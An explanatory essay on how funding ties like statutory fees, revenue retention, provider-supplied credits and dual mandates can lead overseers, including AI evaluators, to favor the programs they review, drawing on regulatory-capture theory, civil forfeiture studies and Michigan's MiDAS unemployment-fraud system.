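# How funding ties can turn AI oversight bodies into advocates for the programs they review

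## What a funding tie is and what it means for an overseer to become an advocate

Oversight bodies judge whether an activity is safe, lawful or effective. Such a body has a funding tie when its money, staff or access depends on the program it judges or on the people who run that program. Scholars of regulation have worried about this kind of dependence since the railroad era, and the same worry now applies to the bodies that review artificial intelligence. U.S. federal agencies, for example, have Chief AI Officers, whose duties include reducing the risks of their agencies' higher-impact AI systems. According to the White House's April 2025 *Fact Sheet*, these officers would also serve as "change agents and AI advocates."

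An overseer is any public or private body whose job is to judge whether a program or product is safe, lawful or effective, such as a regulator, an accounting firm or a nonprofit that tests AI models. The program is whatever the overseer judges, which may be an AI system, a project or a line of business, and it includes the people and budget behind it. An overseer becomes a program advocate when its judgments systematically favor continuing or expanding the program. A single generous verdict is no sign of advocacy, because even competent overseers sometimes approve the wrong thing. An overseer can also be an advocate without campaigning for the program, through its choice of which tests to run or how gently it describes a failure in a report.

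### Corruption, capture and built-in ties

Corruption is the easiest problem to recognize. An official takes a bribe in exchange for a decision, and the remedy is to catch the people involved.

Capture is slower and usually legal. It means that the regulated side steers an overseer's decisions toward its own interests and away from the public's. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) describes the usual definition along these lines as "20,000-foot" and calls for more rigor. The regulated side may lobby, offer jobs to former officials, or just stay in constant contact with the overseer.

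A funding tie built into the overseer's own budget or duties can influence the overseer without anyone bribing or lobbying it. Suppose a safety office gets its income from a charge on every product it approves. Even if the staff are scrupulous and have never met an executive, each approval still pays part of next year's salaries. Replacing them wouldn't help much, since their successors would inherit the same budget.

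The economist Alfred Kahn described a version of this in 1971, in a passage reprinted in the Technology Liberation Front's collection of quotations on capture (2010). Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for keeping a service going comes "increasingly and understandably" to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver. As "understandably" indicates, he was not accusing anyone of bad faith. In the same collection, the security writer Bruce Schneier says that an agency that exists only because of an industry has an interest in keeping that industry flourishing.

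Some leading definitions of capture require firms to act on the agency. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, describes capture as the firms' conquest of the agency and distinguishes it from regulation that the legislature meant to serve the firms from the start. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count something as capture only if it comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself." When a legislature writes a fee into law and the agency drifts toward approval to protect its income, the agency may well have become a program advocate even if no firm did anything, but neither definition would count it as captured.

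### The main kinds of tie

| Funding tie | How it works | Who gains what when the program continues |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue retention | An agency keeps some of the money its own decisions bring in | The agency gains income to spend beyond its regular budget |
| Statutory fees | The law requires firms to pay the overseer, per application or per year | The overseer gains fees, and the staff they support, as long as firms keep applying or operating |
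| Auditee-pays contracts | The party under review chooses and pays its reviewer | The reviewer gains repeat business |
| Free computing credits and access | An AI company gives an evaluator free use of its models, or a closer look at them | The evaluator keeps the means to do its work |
| Donors with stakes in the industry | A funder who also invests in the industry pays for staff or research | The donor's investments gain value; the overseer improves its chance of another grant |
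| Dual mandate | A law or order assigns the overseer to promote an activity and to police it | The overseer gains success in half of its mission, and a case for a bigger budget |
| Operational ownership | The overseer itself builds, buys or runs the program | The overseer's leaders keep the staff, money and reputation they have put into it |

Funding ties differ in who can change or end them and how quickly. Changing a statutory fee requires an act of the legislature. A client can drop an auditor when the contract ends, and an AI company may be able to withdraw free credits at any time.

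*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) builds this difference into its scoring of AI evaluation projects. It counts resources as under the evaluator's own authority if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at its discretion. Philanthropic grants meet this standard, while credits from a provider receive only a "partial" score. The paper also draws on researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Evaluators can feel this pressure without being threatened, because they can anticipate losing access.

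But grants run out too, and then the donor's other investments matter. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, gives an example from early U.S. policy on AI. It cites Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office. Schmidt was also investing in AI companies, and he chaired a national commission that urged Congress to spend much more on AI research. These ties are clear, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed the commission's advice, because a commission on AI and national security with no investors on it might have asked for the money anyway.

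### From life cycles to a standard of proof

Long before anyone had a theory to explain it, people noticed that overseers can come to favor the industries they oversee. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things."

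The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned this aging into a theory in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. In Posner's summary, a commission passes through gestation, youth, a maturity that Bernstein also called "the process of devitalization," and old age and decline. Weingast (1978) offered a possible political explanation. A reform movement, such as the farmers who fought for railroad regulation, wins an agency. The movement then fades while the industry stays, so eventually only the industry rewards politicians for what the agency does. Weingast objected that Bernstein never specified the mechanism and that some agencies revive. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, took up antitrust and consumer protection again after years of sheltering small businesses from competition. Bernstein himself observed in *The Regulatory Process*, an article from the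 early 1960s, that the claim of industry control had gained credence "partly by repetition" and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of it.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry normally obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." On this view, an agency that protects its industry is serving its original purpose, not declining from it. Stigler listed four things an industry wants from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. A small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so the industry tends to get its way. Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers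 owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

That is decent evidence that interest groups mattered to truck rules, but it is far from establishing a general law of regulation. Fifty years later, a contributor to ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's own Stigler Center, wrote that Stigler "overclaims" in the famous sentence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article doesn't contain the phrase "regulatory capture." His theory is also limited as an account of funding ties because it starts from what the industry wants rather than what the overseer needs.

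Carpenter and Moss criticize the quality of the evidence. Stigler recommended deducing a policy's true purpose from its effects, but they think this proves far too little. Nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They also object to treating Olney's letter as proof that the railroads captured their commission, as scholars have done for decades. The letter records what one interested lawyer expected to happen and isn't direct evidence that it did. Evidence of motive isn't enough either. If neighbors hear a father and son quarreling days before the father's murder, the police should talk to the son, but a court shouldn't convict him because of the quarrel alone.

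Their own standard has three parts. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead scholars to miss some real cases. They doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, meets it. The board is about the best example anyone has, because it admitted no new major carrier between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article.

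They also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but still leave the public better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the whole regulatory arrangement. The same distinction makes sense for overseers that become program advocates. An AI evaluator that softens its language but still catches the worst flaws is worth having, but one that passes every system may be worse than none because people will trust its approval.

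### What would count as evidence of a shift

The first two parts of the Carpenter and Moss standard carry over to funding ties. The third, which requires evidence of industry intent, doesn't carry over as it stands, because a built-in tie can sway a reviewer without anyone in the industry intending it. Looking for intent would miss these cases. A critic has to show instead that the tie changed the reviewer's judgment. Two good ways to do this are to compare how tied and untied reviewers judge the same program, or to compare how one reviewer judges before and after the tie changes.

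In an invented example, two teams review the same 100 AI systems against the same standard. The team that depends on the developers for its next contract passes 90 of them, and the team with its own budget passes 70. The gap of 20 systems would count as evidence of advocacy, but the 90 percent pass rate alone would not, because most of the systems may have been fine.

Even then, the comparison can mislead because the two teams seldom review the same systems. Developers who suspect their product is weak may look for a lenient reviewer, while careful developers may prefer a strict one for their reputation, so the difference in pass rates partly reflects which developers chose which team. Assigning reviewers at random removes that problem. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead for a different reason, because funding reforms tend to arrive along with other reforms. If a legislature abolishes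 a fee in the same year that it appoints a tougher director, either change could explain the stricter decisions that follow. It helps to compare the overseer with a similar one whose funding stayed the same over those years.

A gap between reviewers also doesn't show which of them is right. The untied team's judgment might be the skewed one, because an overseer that is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for useful products has a reason to reject systems too often. A tied reviewer with better access may also know more. So the most convincing studies need some outside check, such as a second measurement by someone with nothing at stake, or a record of how the 20 disputed systems later performed. If those systems failed far more often than the ones both teams passed, the tied team was probably too lenient.

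Final verdicts are also only the visible part of a review. An evaluator with a funding tie can skip a test that might reflect badly on the program and still agree with colleagues without one on every test they both ran.

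## Why a dependent overseer leans towards approval

Even scrupulous staff will lean toward approval if it benefits them slightly more than rejection does and they give that difference some weight.

### A simple approval rule

Suppose an overseer believes that a program has probability p of being unsafe. If the overseer approves it, the public gains B when the program is safe and loses L when it is unsafe. If the overseer rejects it, the public neither gains nor loses. An overseer with no stake in the decision should approve whenever the expected benefit, (1 − p)B, exceeds the expected loss, pL, which is true when p is below B/(B + L).

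Now suppose the overseer itself gains t from approving, perhaps in fees or future contracts, and gives this gain a weight of w compared with the public's gains and losses. It will approve whenever (1 − p)B − pL + wt is above zero, or in other words whenever

p < (B + wt)/(B + L)

With B = 10 and L = 90, an overseer without a tie accepts a risk of up to 10 percent. If wt is 10, the limit doubles to 20 percent.

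The two overseers agree about most programs. Both approve a program with a 3 percent chance of being unsafe and reject one with a 40 percent chance. They disagree only when the chance is between 10 and 20 percent. A program at 15 percent has an expected value to the public of 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so an overseer should stop it, but the tie adds 10 for the tied overseer, which approves it. The tie therefore matters most when many programs fall in the 10 to 20 percent range. An overseer can't prove its independence by pointing to the terrible programs it has rejected, because a tied overseer would have rejected those too.

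The weight w varies from person to person, and the economist William Niskanen's seems to have been very low. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recalls that when students asked how to reconcile good analysis with what clients wanted, Niskanen answered, "Keep your bags packed." A few years later he left his job as chief economist at Ford rather than prepare analyses in support of import quotas on cars. The weight also depends on circumstances, since an evaluator that may miss payroll next month probably can't risk annoying a client the way one with two years of money in the bank can. Theory doesn't determine how large w is in practice, so we need evidence such as the field experiment in which researchers changed who paid pollution auditors.

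Fear of blame makes the overseer less inclined to approve. If it expects a further penalty k whenever a program it approved turns out unsafe, the denominator becomes B + L + k. In the example, a k of 100 would bring the limit back down to 10 percent. But blame only works as a deterrent if people notice the harm and trace it to the approval while the officials who signed it still care about their reputation at the oversight body.

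### How a flat fee can reward approval

A reviewer might reply that it gets the same fee whatever it concludes. That is true of today's fee, but a favorable report may make the next contract more likely. The gain from approval is then

t = (chance of renewal after a favorable report − chance after an adverse one) × value of the future work

If the client renews 90 percent of the time after a favorable report and 50 percent of the time after an adverse one, and the future work is worth 5, then t = 0.4 × 5 = 2. A reviewer with a w of 1 would raise its limit from 10 to 12 percent. One with a w of 5, perhaps because this client keeps it in business, would raise it to 20 percent. The fee is neutral only if the chance of renewal is the same after either report, or if the reviewer doesn't care about the future work.

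A client can encourage approval without explicitly promising anything in return. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, study firms that reward accommodating regulators with later jobs. Because the law forbids an explicit exchange, the firm can offer only an informal promise, which the regulator may not trust. But everyone can see whom the firm hires, so hiring an accommodating regulator shows future regulators that the firm rewards such behavior. Contract renewals could work the same way, since reviewers in a small field tend to know who lost a client and why.

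### What readers lose

People read reviews because they can't judge the program themselves. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 programs are unsafe, and two reviewers each assess every program. The careful reviewer passes 90 percent of the safe programs and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, while the lenient reviewer passes 98 percent of the safe programs and 60 percent of the unsafe ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
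|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 800 safe programs | 720 | 784 |
| Passes among the 200 unsafe programs | 20 | 120 |
| Chance that a program with a pass is unsafe | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Chance that a program without a pass is unsafe | 69% | 83% |
| Net value to the public of following every verdict (B = 10, L = 90) | +5,400 | −2,960 |

A pass from the lenient reviewer lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 13, but anyone who accepts at most a 10 percent risk should stay away both before and after the pass. If they trust the pass and go ahead, the public ends up worse off than if nobody had approved anything. The lenient reviewer's rejections are more convincing than the careful reviewer's, because a program has to look worse to get one.

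Careful reviewers also suffer if readers can't tell them from less careful ones. If each kind does half of all reviews, a pass leaves a risk of about 8.5 percent. A pass known to come from a careful reviewer would leave a risk of 2.7 percent, but careful reviewers can't get credit for the difference, which makes it harder to charge for the extra care.

### Where a lean can enter a review

The approval rule treats a review as a single decision, but a real review involves many smaller decisions, and an overseer can favor the program in any of them.

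| Step | How an overseer might favor an AI program |
|---|---|
| Scope | Review the chatbot but leave out the software tools that customers will connect to it |
| Choice of tests | Start with the tests the system will probably pass, and run out of time for the others |
| Pass mark | Accept a failure rate of 2 percent where an untied reviewer would insist on 1 percent |
| Wording | Describe a serious failure as an area for improvement |
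| Timing | Deliver the bad news after the launch |
| Publication | Publish favorable reports and keep the rest confidential |
| Follow-up | Close a finding because the developer promised to fix it, without testing again |

Only the pass mark corresponds directly to the limit in the approval rule. The scope and choice of tests affect what the overseer knows, so a reviewer who skipped the most worrying test may sincerely believe the risk is 8 percent. Wording, timing and publication affect what everyone else knows.

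Small leans towards approval also add up. Suppose a serious flaw gets fixed only if the reviewer handles all seven steps properly, and the steps are independent. A reviewer who gets each step right 98 percent of the time will get the flaw fixed 87 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, which might look like ordinary human error at any one step, the flaw gets fixed 48 percent of the time.

### Budgets, careers and tasks that are easy to count

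A private auditor clearly wants repeat business, but it's less obvious why a public agency, which has no shareholders and pays fixed salaries, would care about funding. In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures.

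In Niskanen's model, a sponsor such as a legislature gives a bureau a lump sum for everything it produces, and the bureau has no competitors. A competitive firm stops expanding when one more unit would cost more than its price. The bureau keeps expanding until its budget just covers its total costs, or until the sponsor would see no value in another unit. In the first case, the bureau spends no more than its output requires, but it produces more than is worth the cost. In the second, it also produces too much, and its budget may exceed what the output requires, an excess Niskanen called "fat."

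According to Weimer, it troubled Niskanen that the most common case in his model was a bureau that did too much, but efficiently. In 1975 he revised the theory so that officials want income and perks, and therefore care about the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the job. Civil service rules stop them from keeping this money, so they benefit from it in other ways, such as easier management. They also have a reason to hide the gap, since a sponsor who learned the true costs might cut next year's budget.

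Weimer calls the empirical record "mixed" and refers readers to *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991), a collection that covers the first two decades of tests. The theory is hard to test because its predictions depend on how closely the sponsor watches the bureau, and the 1975 version adds perks, which researchers can't easily observe. Some evidence also runs against it. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) notes that agencies often refuse new tasks, which is odd if officials want their agencies to grow. He suggests that officials may avoid work they aren't sure they're good at, though he concedes that fear of extra oversight or a clash of cultures might explain the refusals better. By 1991, Niskanen accepted that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces.

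Applied to overseers, the theory mainly explains why a public body might care about money. It doesn't imply that every budget-seeking overseer leans towards approval. If the legislature provides more money after each scandal, an ambitious overseer has a reason to find scandals. An overseer leans towards approval when its budget grows with the number of approvals or the size of the industry.

Officials can also gain from a program's survival even if their agency gets no more money. Tirole describes a defense official whose superiors judge him by whether his programs start and keep going. He has little reason to control costs. Since he isn't trying to, his superiors would learn little about his talent from the costs, so they have little reason to look at them either. This pattern can sustain itself even if everyone would prefer cheaper weapons. Tirole cites an estimate that the manager of a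 U.S. weapons program must spend 30 to 50 percent of his time defending it inside the Pentagon and Congress. An official who builds a career on launching AI tools could neglect their failures for much the same reason.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for results can make this worse. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of progress on each. Attention is limited, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The standard example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but critics feared they would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill whatever the test covers. Some might also cheat. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught passing test answers to her students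 to improve her own performance rating.

The case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the competing tasks get harder to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is the best contract even when one task can be measured well. It is easy to count the reviews an overseer completes and the weeks each one takes, but not the accidents it prevents. So a fee per completed review, or a target for fast decisions, will tend to pull attention toward finishing and away from the slow tests that might find a problem. This can favor approval even if the fee is the same for approvals and rejections, because approving is often the quicker way to finish a review.

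Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing work between two people should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first, even if both are equally able. This is one argument for splitting a regulator that both promotes and polices an industry, because an industry's growth is easier to measure than its safety.

### Overseers who keep quiet

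Niskanen's bureau hides its own costs, but an overseer can also hide what it knows about the firm it oversees. Laffont and Tirole built a theory on this possibility in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in final form in 1991). The players are a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and Congress relies on the agency to find out. Sometimes the agency learns nothing, and then it has to say so because it can't forge evidence. But when it learns the truth, it can either report it or claim that its search failed.

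An efficient firm wants Congress to think its costs might be high, because Congress would then pay it more. So the firm gains if an agency that discovers its low costs keeps quiet. Outright bribes are possible but uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list other ways for a firm to reward this silence, such as future jobs, friendly personal relationships, help through elected officials with influence over the agency, and not criticizing the agency's management in public.

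Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for evidence. Suppose the agency's silence would be worth 12 to the firm, and the firm has to spend 1.5 to give the agency something worth 1. The firm can then offer the agency at most 8, so Congress has to pay at least 8 for a revealing report. Because this is expensive, Congress also has reason to reduce what the firm can gain from silence. Contracts that reimburse most of the firm's costs leave it little profit from a secret, but also little reason to be efficient.

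Laffont and Tirole admit that their public-spirited Congress is "clearly an oversimplification," since interest groups influence legislators too. Their model also assumes that the firm and the agency strike a deal, which isn't necessary when a funding tie is built in.

One useful result for AI review is that an interest group has more influence over an agency when it wants the agency to hide information than when it wants the agency to reveal it. If an AI system may launch unless a reviewer finds a serious hazard, the developer benefits when the reviewer stays quiet. If the developer must first prove that the system is safe, the reviewer's silence delays the launch, so the developer wants the reviewer to report, though perhaps without the unfavorable evidence. The same funding tie is therefore probably more dangerous where the burden of proof lies on those who want to stop the program.

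### Two partisans or one neutral

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that it is sometimes better to hire two partisans than to look for a perfectly neutral overseer. Tirole sketched a version of their model in 1993, and it's simple enough to work through.

Suppose a government must decide whether to expand a program, halt it, or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding it and evidence for halting it. Searching for each kind costs the investigator 10 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The government acts on the evidence if only one kind turns up, and leaves the program alone if neither or both do. Crucially, assume the investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision, because nobody can specify in advance what good evidence looks like.

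Offer a single investigator 100 for any decision to change course, in either direction. Searching on one side brings an expected 60 − 10 = 50. Searching on both sides leads to a change only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time, so it brings 48 − 20 = 28. The investigator will search on one side and stop, because a second discovery could cancel out the first. Raising the reward to 1,000 doesn't help, since the comparison becomes 590 against 460. Tirole shows that whenever a search succeeds more than half the time, no reward of this kind will get one person to look in both directions. (If searches usually fail, a large enough reward can.)

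Suppose two investigators are each paid only when their own side wins. If each side wins 24 percent of the time, a prize of about 42 covers the cost of searching, so both will search. Courts work roughly like this. Nobody expects the defense lawyer to volunteer evidence against the client, because the prosecutor has a strong incentive to look for it.

The argument assumes that the government cannot pay directly for each piece of evidence. If it could, one investigator would be enough. Partisans also hide evidence that hurts their side. If the other side finds nothing, the government may leave a program alone when an impartial investigator might have settled the question. In laboratory experiments modeled on trials, opposing parties revealed the truth better than a single investigator under some starting conditions and worse under others.

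Later theory makes the case for partisans more conditional. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) looks at an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but disagrees about the facts. Such an adviser searches harder for evidence, partly in the hope of persuading the decision maker, but also withholds more of it. The paper finds that, on balance, a little disagreement is better than none. The benefit disappears if the decision maker lets the adviser decide, because the adviser then has nobody to persuade. It also largely depends on the disagreement being sincere. An adviser who merely prefers a different result has no reason to expect the evidence to help their case, so hiring a skeptic of a program may work better than hiring someone who would just profit from its failure.

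*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) found that a decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones, because each expert puts less into gathering information when the other is gathering it too. In this model, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's, the decision maker can't commit in advance to paying for outcomes.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that once experts have their evidence, the effect of adding a second expert depends on whether it costs more to reveal evidence or to hide it. Revealing evidence can be expensive if it requires lawyers or gives away trade secrets. An expert who stays silent to save money leaves the decision maker with too low an opinion of the expert's case. If a second expert is going to speak, the first can expect that testimony to correct some of the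 error, and so has less reason to pay for disclosure. Both experts may then reveal less, and the decision maker can end up worse off than with one expert. When hiding evidence costs more, an expert who hides bad news still enjoys an undeserved good opinion, but the other expert's testimony will tend to correct it. Hiding the news therefore gains less, and an additional expert always helps.

Penalties for concealment are useful alongside an opposing party. In January 2015, for example, U.S. regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. An AI developer or evaluator that risked a similar fine for hiding a test result would have more reason to publish it, and even more if someone else was also running tests.

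A tied reviewer does the most harm when nobody is paid to look for evidence against the program. In the worked example, suppose the only investigator earns money when the program expands and looks only for favorable evidence. The investigator finds it 60 percent of the time, and each time the program expands. If there were also an opposing investigator, the program would expand only 24 percent of the time. In the remaining 36 percent of cases, the program expands even though a search would have found evidence against it. The tied reviewer may not have lied or hidden anything, and every favorable finding could be accurate.

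## Overseers that keep a share of the money

Revenue retention, which gives an overseer a cut of a program's proceeds, is the most direct way to reward it for letting the program expand. Much of the research on this concerns American police departments, which in most states can keep the cash and cars they seize. Police judge whether the property is linked to crime, and their department gets the money only if they judge that it is. Unlike an oversight body, though, they aren't reviewing somebody else's program.

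### From windfall to salaries

Suppose an agency that licenses AI systems gets $8 million a year from the legislature and keeps 2 percent of the sales of every system it approves. In the first year those sales total $100 million, so the agency keeps $2 million and buys equipment. The next year it uses the money to hire reviewers, and one of them finds a serious flaw in the best-selling system, which has $60 million in sales. Suspending that system would cost the agency $1.2 million a year, or 12 percent of its budget, and some of the new reviewers would probably lose their jobs. In the approval rule, wt (the overseer's own gain from approving, times the weight it gives that gain) has gone up, although the fee hasn't changed.

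Suppose the legislature notices the $2 million and cuts its own contribution to $6 million. The agency is no richer than before the fee existed, but a quarter of its budget now depends on sales, and the suspension would cost it 15 percent. The agency could suspend the system without worrying if it trusted the legislature to make up the loss, but I doubt many budget officers would count on that.

Police chiefs differ on whether their departments need forfeiture money. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok 2019) quotes a Missouri chief, Kenneth Burton, who called it "kind of like pennies from heaven" and said his department tried not to use it for anything it depended on. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson 2004) cites a survey in which 30 to 45 percent of law enforcement executives agreed that their budgets needed the money. *To Serve and Collect* reports that in 2012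 fines and forfeitures equaled 15 percent of operating expenses on average, and more than 90 percent in one department out of a hundred.

### Police who keep what they seize

In civil forfeiture, police take property they suspect is connected to a crime, and prosecutors then bring a case against the property itself, as in *U.S. v. One 2003 Mercedes Benz CL500*. The owner has no right to a free lawyer and often has to sue to get the property back, so few people try. In most states the police can keep all of the proceeds, though in Maine the money goes to the state's general fund. Local police can get around a strict state law by working with federal agents and receiving up to 80 percent of the proceeds under a federal sharing program.

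Baicker and Jacobson (2007) studied how a county's police budget changed in the year after its police seized more. They collected records of police seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and combined them with federal forfeiture records and county budgets, mostly from the 1990s.

Counties cut police funding when police seized more money. Each extra dollar seized through the federal program was associated with a $1.55 reduction in what the county gave police, or 95 cents if the estimate allows for separate trends in each state. Both figures are imprecise, but they are consistent with counties taking back the full amount. For seizures under state programs, the reduction was only 26 to 42 cents, and the margin of error was wide enough that it could have been zero. Counties with larger deficits took back more. Most of the money seems to have gone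 to courts and jails.

Causation might run the other way, since police who expect a budget cut could seize more to make up for it. To check, Baicker and Jacobson used mayoral elections, which tend to raise police spending for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar of police spending led to about 6 cents less in seizures. This effect is far too small to explain the county cuts, but it is modest evidence that police seize more when they need the money.

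Police also responded to how much of the money they actually kept. Where state law gave them 10 percentage points more of the proceeds, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, and a further 9 cents where counties took back relatively little. The combined difference is about a quarter of the $1.14 average under state programs. In the states where counties took back little, the same 10-point difference was associated with roughly 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, compared with an average of 446. Elsewhere it was associated with almost no difference in arrests.

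Where police kept more of the money, their drug arrests also leaned further toward possession and away from sales, which makes financial sense because buyers carry cash. In the 1980s, New York City police had orders to set up roadblocks on the southbound lanes of Interstate 95, where they could find buyers with money, rather than on the northbound lanes, where they could find sellers with drugs.

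The main weakness is that state sharing rules didn't change in the years with seizure data, so the comparison is between states. States that let police keep more of what they seized may also have had voters who wanted tougher drug enforcement.

Makowsky and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They used 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012 to test whether a local budget deficit affects arrests differently where police can keep at least half of the proceeds. The effect differs for drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people, but not for drug arrests of white people or for all drug arrests combined. Arrests for drunk driving follow the same pattern, but arrests for violent crime, which bring in less money, mostly don't.

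By the paper's own estimates, a deficit larger by 10 percent of local spending is associated with about 12 percent fewer drug arrests of Black people where police can't keep the proceeds, and with almost no change where they can. So retention seems to have protected drug enforcement from cutbacks more than it expanded it, though the paper describes the effect as an increase in arrests. Only about a tenth of the data comes from states without retention, so this comparison depends heavily on what else was happening in those few states.

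Other studies find much smaller effects. *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing* (Kelly and Kole, 2016) found some statistical signs that police change their behavior in response to forfeiture, but called the effects "very weak" in economic terms. New Mexico provides a cleaner test, because in 2015 it abolished civil forfeiture and barred police from keeping the proceeds of any forfeiture. The Institute for Justice's *Despite Dark Warnings, Study Shows New Mexico's Civil Forfeiture Reform Did Not* (2024) reports that neither crime nor arrests changed significantly compared with Colorado and Texas. The institute, which campaigns against forfeiture, presents this as proof that reform is safe. But the result also weakens the case against forfeiture, because if police had been making many drug arrests for the money, those arrests should have fallen when the money stopped.

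*Is Sharing Really Caring?* (Buzzard, 2023), a master's thesis, looked at the first three months of 2016, when the Justice Department suspended its sharing payments. Police could still work with federal agents but didn't know whether they would ever get paid for it again. Departments that had taken part in the program showed no clear change in crimes solved per resident, compared with departments that hadn't. Three months may have been too short for police to change their habits.

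The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Brian Kelly, whose 2016 paper found weak effects, later concluded that forfeiture does little to help solve crimes and that "police do use forfeiture to raise revenue," in a statement quoted in Reason's *Asset Forfeiture Funding Has Little Impact on Solving Crimes, Says New Study*. Goldstein, Sances and You, in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, found that police in cities that get more of their revenue from fees solve violent crimes at lower rates, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided attention would predict. There is decent evidence that police seize more when they keep more of the proceeds, but weaker evidence that they arrest more people.

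### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated decisions that brought in money. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed unemployment claims and decided which claimants had committed fraud.

MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and it could spread those wages evenly over the quarter's weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in January and February, lost the job, and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned $500 a week in March. The system sent a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer in time, it could find fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent many findings to out-of-date addresses, and that people who missed the 30-day appeal deadline lost the chance to argue their case. A lawyer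 quoted in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) said the findings also didn't explain the discrepancy.

Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest. The state could collect by taking wages and tax refunds. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, reports that the state's penalties and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

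There were plenty of warnings. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued that same month. In August the agency withdrew about 8,500 fraud cases from the courts to re-examine them. It had confirmed only 8 percent of those it re-examined, according to a spokesperson's statement reported in The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*. Employees then took over the fraud decisions.

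Many accounts say that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time. That figure comes from an early review, and Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) attaches it to a little over 20,000 wrongly accused people. Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which is too high. The fullest count is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

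| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that's about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. In most of them, the claimant had received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. Intent justified the penalty, which made up four-fifths of the bill.

The state agreed to refund more than $20.8 million. Many of the accused had never paid, so they were due no refund. The Sugar Law Center's suit ended in a settlement in early 2017, and the agency agreed to review old cases. In a separate class action, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that a judge said in January 2024 he would approve a settlement of roughly $20 million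 for more than 3,000 people. Kohl says the agency was still pursuing people who had missed the deadline.

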